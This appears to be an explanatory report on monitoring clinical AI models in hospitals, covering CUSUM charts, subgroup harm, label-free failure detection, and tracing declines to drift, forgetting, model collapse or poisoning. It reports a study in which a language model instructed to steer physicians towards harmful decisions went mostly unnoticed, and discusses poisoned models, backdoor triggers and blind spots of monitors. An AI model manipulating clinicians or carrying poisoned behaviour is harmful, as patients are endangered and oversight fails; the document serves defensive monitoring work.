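A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence over time instead. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, describe a version that gives each case a weight W and keeps a running total S:

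S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

W_t = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if case t is an error

W_t = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) if it is not

Here p is the normal error rate, and R is the multiple by which the odds of an error must rise before the hospital wants an alarm. If p is 5% and R is 2, the chart is designed to detect a rise in the error rate to about 9.5%. Each error adds 0.64 to the total, and each correct note subtracts 0.05. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of correct notes doesn't delay a later alarm.

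Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when the total passes 2. Reviewers might find the following:

| Notes | Result | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Error | 0.64 |
| 3–7 | Correct | 0.40 |
| 8 | Error | 1.04 |
| 9–11 | Correct | 0.90 |
| 12 | Error | 1.54 |
| 13–14 | Correct | 1.45 |
| 15 | Error | 2.09 (alarm) |

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but detects real problems later. Sibanda and Sibanda calculated both effects for a chart that monitored how many newborns at a Bristol hospital were in poor condition five minutes after birth. For first-time mothers the normal rate was 0.6%, and they wanted to detect a 50% rise in the odds. With a limit of 1, the chart would on average give a false alarm every 1,730 births and detect a rise of that size after 710. With a limit of 1.5, these figures were 4,420 and 1,300.

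They then applied charts with a limit of 1 to 4,028 births from 2005, with separate charts for first-time and other mothers, and got four alarms for a rising rate. By their own figures, chance alone would have produced nearly two. The rate for the whole year was higher than before, 0.67% instead of 0.44%, but each alarm on its own was weak evidence of a problem.

The usefulness of a CUSUM chart depends on the signal it tracks. Luis and colleagues used one to track how often the imaging models reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. An alarm shows that the model reports a finding more or less often than expected, which could be correct if the disease has become more or less common. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge, but they have not tested this.

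### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a model's error rate is 5%, and after an update it rises to 25% for a group that makes up 2% of patients. The overall error rate becomes:

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 25% = 5.4%

For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the approximate number of labelled cases is:

n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

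Here p₀ is the old error rate, which the hospital already knows well, and p₁ is the new one. For a rise from 5% to 5.4%, n is about 24,000. If experts review 50 notes a week, reaching that number takes more than nine years. Within the affected group, the formula gives 16 cases, but it is inaccurate for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives about 20. Even if the hospital samples patients at random, it needs only about 1,000 labelled cases to include 20 from the group.

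The hospital has to know which groups to look at, and it can keep a separate chart for each one it has reason to worry about, such as patients with a rare disease or those whose notes are in another language. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes CUSUM charts of this kind for an imaging model. Each additional chart adds false alarms, and collecting enough cases from a small group may take months.

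Sometimes a hospital should combine data instead of dividing it. Kellogg and colleagues recommend monitoring together all the tools that use the same ability of a language model. Suppose three tools, for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions, each normally make ten important omissions a month, and this month each makes 15. Each tool is only 1.6 standard deviations above normal (5/√10), which happens fairly often by chance. Together they make 45 omissions instead of 30, which is 2.7 standard deviations above normal (15/√30). In a hypothetical example by Kellogg and colleagues, a hospital pools the data, finds that omissions occur when the input is too long, and fixes all three tools by shortening it.

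Kellogg and colleagues also argue that a general language model won't inevitably get worse as patients change, because it never trained on a particular hospital's patients. This argument is weaker for a model that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own notes to predict readmission, because that model has learned local patterns that can change.

### Monitoring without labels

Researchers have also tried to detect failing models without knowing the correct answers. One method, D3M, looks for disagreement between slightly different versions of a model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a classifier whose last layer learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. They create each version by drawing a set of weights from this range. The versions mostly agree on patients like those in the training data but may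 disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Before release, the software takes random samples of patients held back from training. For each sample, it compares the main model with the other versions and records the highest rate of disagreement. After release, it calculates the same rate for each batch of new patients. For example, if the rate was below 8% in 95% of the earlier samples and is now 14%, the software raises an alarm. By design, about 5% of batches would cause a false alarm even if nothing had changed, which is two to three a year with weekly checks.

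Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records with a model that predicts the risk of death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and tested it on later data, one half-year at a time. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M gave few false alarms, fewer than other methods. They then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

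Results on public medical datasets were less consistent. The table shows how often D3M and an older method, Detectron, detected a known decline, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%.

| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease records | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart disease records | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Tissue images | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
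| Tissue images | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

On the heart records, D3M's detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, so a hospital's monitor could perform much worse than average. Detectron was often more accurate, but it needs the original training data and has to fine-tune models during monitoring. D3M needs neither, which makes it easier to use where privacy rules restrict access to old records.

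D3M can miss concept drift, because if patients' records look the same, the versions won't disagree more than before. It could also miss poisoning, because all the versions share every layer except the last and could repeat the same false answer. D3M needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it could monitor a language model that predicts readmission but not one that writes summaries.

Monitoring only changes in the input can be misleading. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that compares tissue images with short text descriptions to decide whether they show a tumour. They used images from three hospitals as the reference and images from two others, which used different scanners, as new data. By one measure, images from the first new hospital differed from the reference about 130 times as much as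 reference samples normally did, and images from the second about 270 times as much. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first new hospital but rose slightly at the second, even though the second's images differed more from the reference.

The model's confidence was a better guide. Guan and Zhou measured how far its predicted probabilities were from 50%:

confidence = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

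Confidence here is the difference between the two predicted probabilities, so predictions of 90% and 10% give 0.8, and predictions of 53% and 47% give 0.06. Average confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where performance fell, and rose by about 0.1 at the other. The team repeated the comparison on 20 batches of images from each hospital, but batches from the same hospital share its scanner and staining, so the evidence linking confidence to performance is closer to two observations than to 40. A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, especially if it learned that answer from many consistent examples.

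### Clinicians as detectors

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch what other checks miss. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of this safeguard. The researchers recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with the help of a language model. They were not told that the researchers had instructed the model to steer them towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other.

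| Result | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected against the misleading model. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with it, 141 reported nothing unusual. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

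The experiment shows how persuasive a hostile model can be, but it didn't test retraining. The researchers instructed the model to pursue a harmful aim, and it could argue for that aim in conversation. A model that has forgotten something has no such aim, and its errors may be easier to notice. A poisoned model could be more like the one in the experiment, since the models that Yang and colleagues poisoned also gave medical reasons for dangerous advice. In a real hospital, colleagues, pharmacists or further test results might also stop some harmful decisions.

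The other 49 of the 190 physicians, about a quarter, reported something unusual. If 20 doctors used such a model and each had the same chance of reporting something, at least one almost certainly would. A hospital could use these reports if it asked for them regularly and compared them across departments. But it would have to distinguish them from complaints about models that work properly, and some patients might already have been harmed by the time enough reports arrived.

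### Finding the cause of a decline

An alarm doesn't show what went wrong. Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data's accuracy first, since a coding error can look like worse care. For a language model, staff should also check whether anyone has changed the prompt, the note templates or the software that retrieves records.

The monitoring team can then run the failing cases through earlier versions of the model. Suppose the current version gets 40 of 200 recent cases wrong. If the previous version gets only ten of those 40 wrong, the update probably caused the problem. If the previous version also gets all 40 wrong, but both versions do well on cases from two years ago, drift is the more likely cause. The team should run each version on every case several times, because a language model's answers can vary between runs.

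Replaying old cases requires the model versions and inputs used at the time. In the study by Luis and colleagues, the monitoring software kept raw data for only 30 days, much less than the six months for which the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs. The team extracted one trust's data too late to analyse the inputs or the models' outputs.

If the update caused the error, the developer can retrain the model without the suspect batch, using the same starting weights and settings. Retraining doesn't give the same model every time, so the developer should repeat this several times and also try leaving out a random batch of the same size. If the error disappears only when the suspect batch is left out, that batch probably caused it. If there are 12 monthly batches and no obvious suspect, the developer can leave out half of them, check whether the error disappears, and keep halving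 the group that could contain the cause. This finds a single bad batch in about four rounds.

Retraining the model without a suspect batch doesn't separate poisoning from forgetting, because leaving out the batch also removes the training that made the model forget. The developer can instead replace the batch with verified notes of the same kind and retrain. If the model still loses its old ability, forgetting is the better explanation. If it doesn't, the original notes were probably wrong, and staff can check who wrote them and whether the errors look deliberate.

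To investigate a suspected backdoor, staff can take a note the model gets wrong and retest it with one sentence removed at a time. If removing a medically irrelevant sentence corrects the model's answer, that sentence may contain the trigger.

Model collapse should develop over several versions, so staff can give each version the same consultations and count the rare findings in its notes. If the count falls with each version, the developer can retrain with human-written notes in place of AI-drafted ones and see whether the findings return.

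Comparing the model with independent models gives further evidence. The table shows the results expected for each kind of damage, based on how it arises. Real cases may have more than one cause.

| Cause | Earlier versions on the failing cases | Retraining | Independent models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | Also fail | Recent correct examples help | Fail if they are also out of date |
| Forgetting | Succeed | Adding old examples helps | Usually succeed |
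| Collapse | Do better the older they are | Human-written notes help | Succeed unless they learned from similar AI text |
| Poisoning | Succeed if they predate the false notes | Removing all the false notes helps if the starting model is clean | Succeed unless they learned from the same false source |

Models from different companies may be less independent than they seem, because they can learn from the same web pages. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

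*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* proposes a monitoring scheme called MEDLEY, which compares the outputs of different models. For an X-ray model, it would compare the current version with the previous two and with other vendors' models, and radiologists would review the cases where they disagree. For a clinical language model, it would compare several general models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, with medical models. MEDLEY has not been validated for detecting poisoning, and its developers have not assessed its cost or whether clinicians could use it.

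Comparing only the last three versions can also miss older poisoning. If a hospital retrains every three months and false notes entered the training data a year ago, all three versions may have learned from them and give the same wrong answer. The hospital would need to keep at least one version from before the false notes arrived, and it won't know in advance how old that version has to be.
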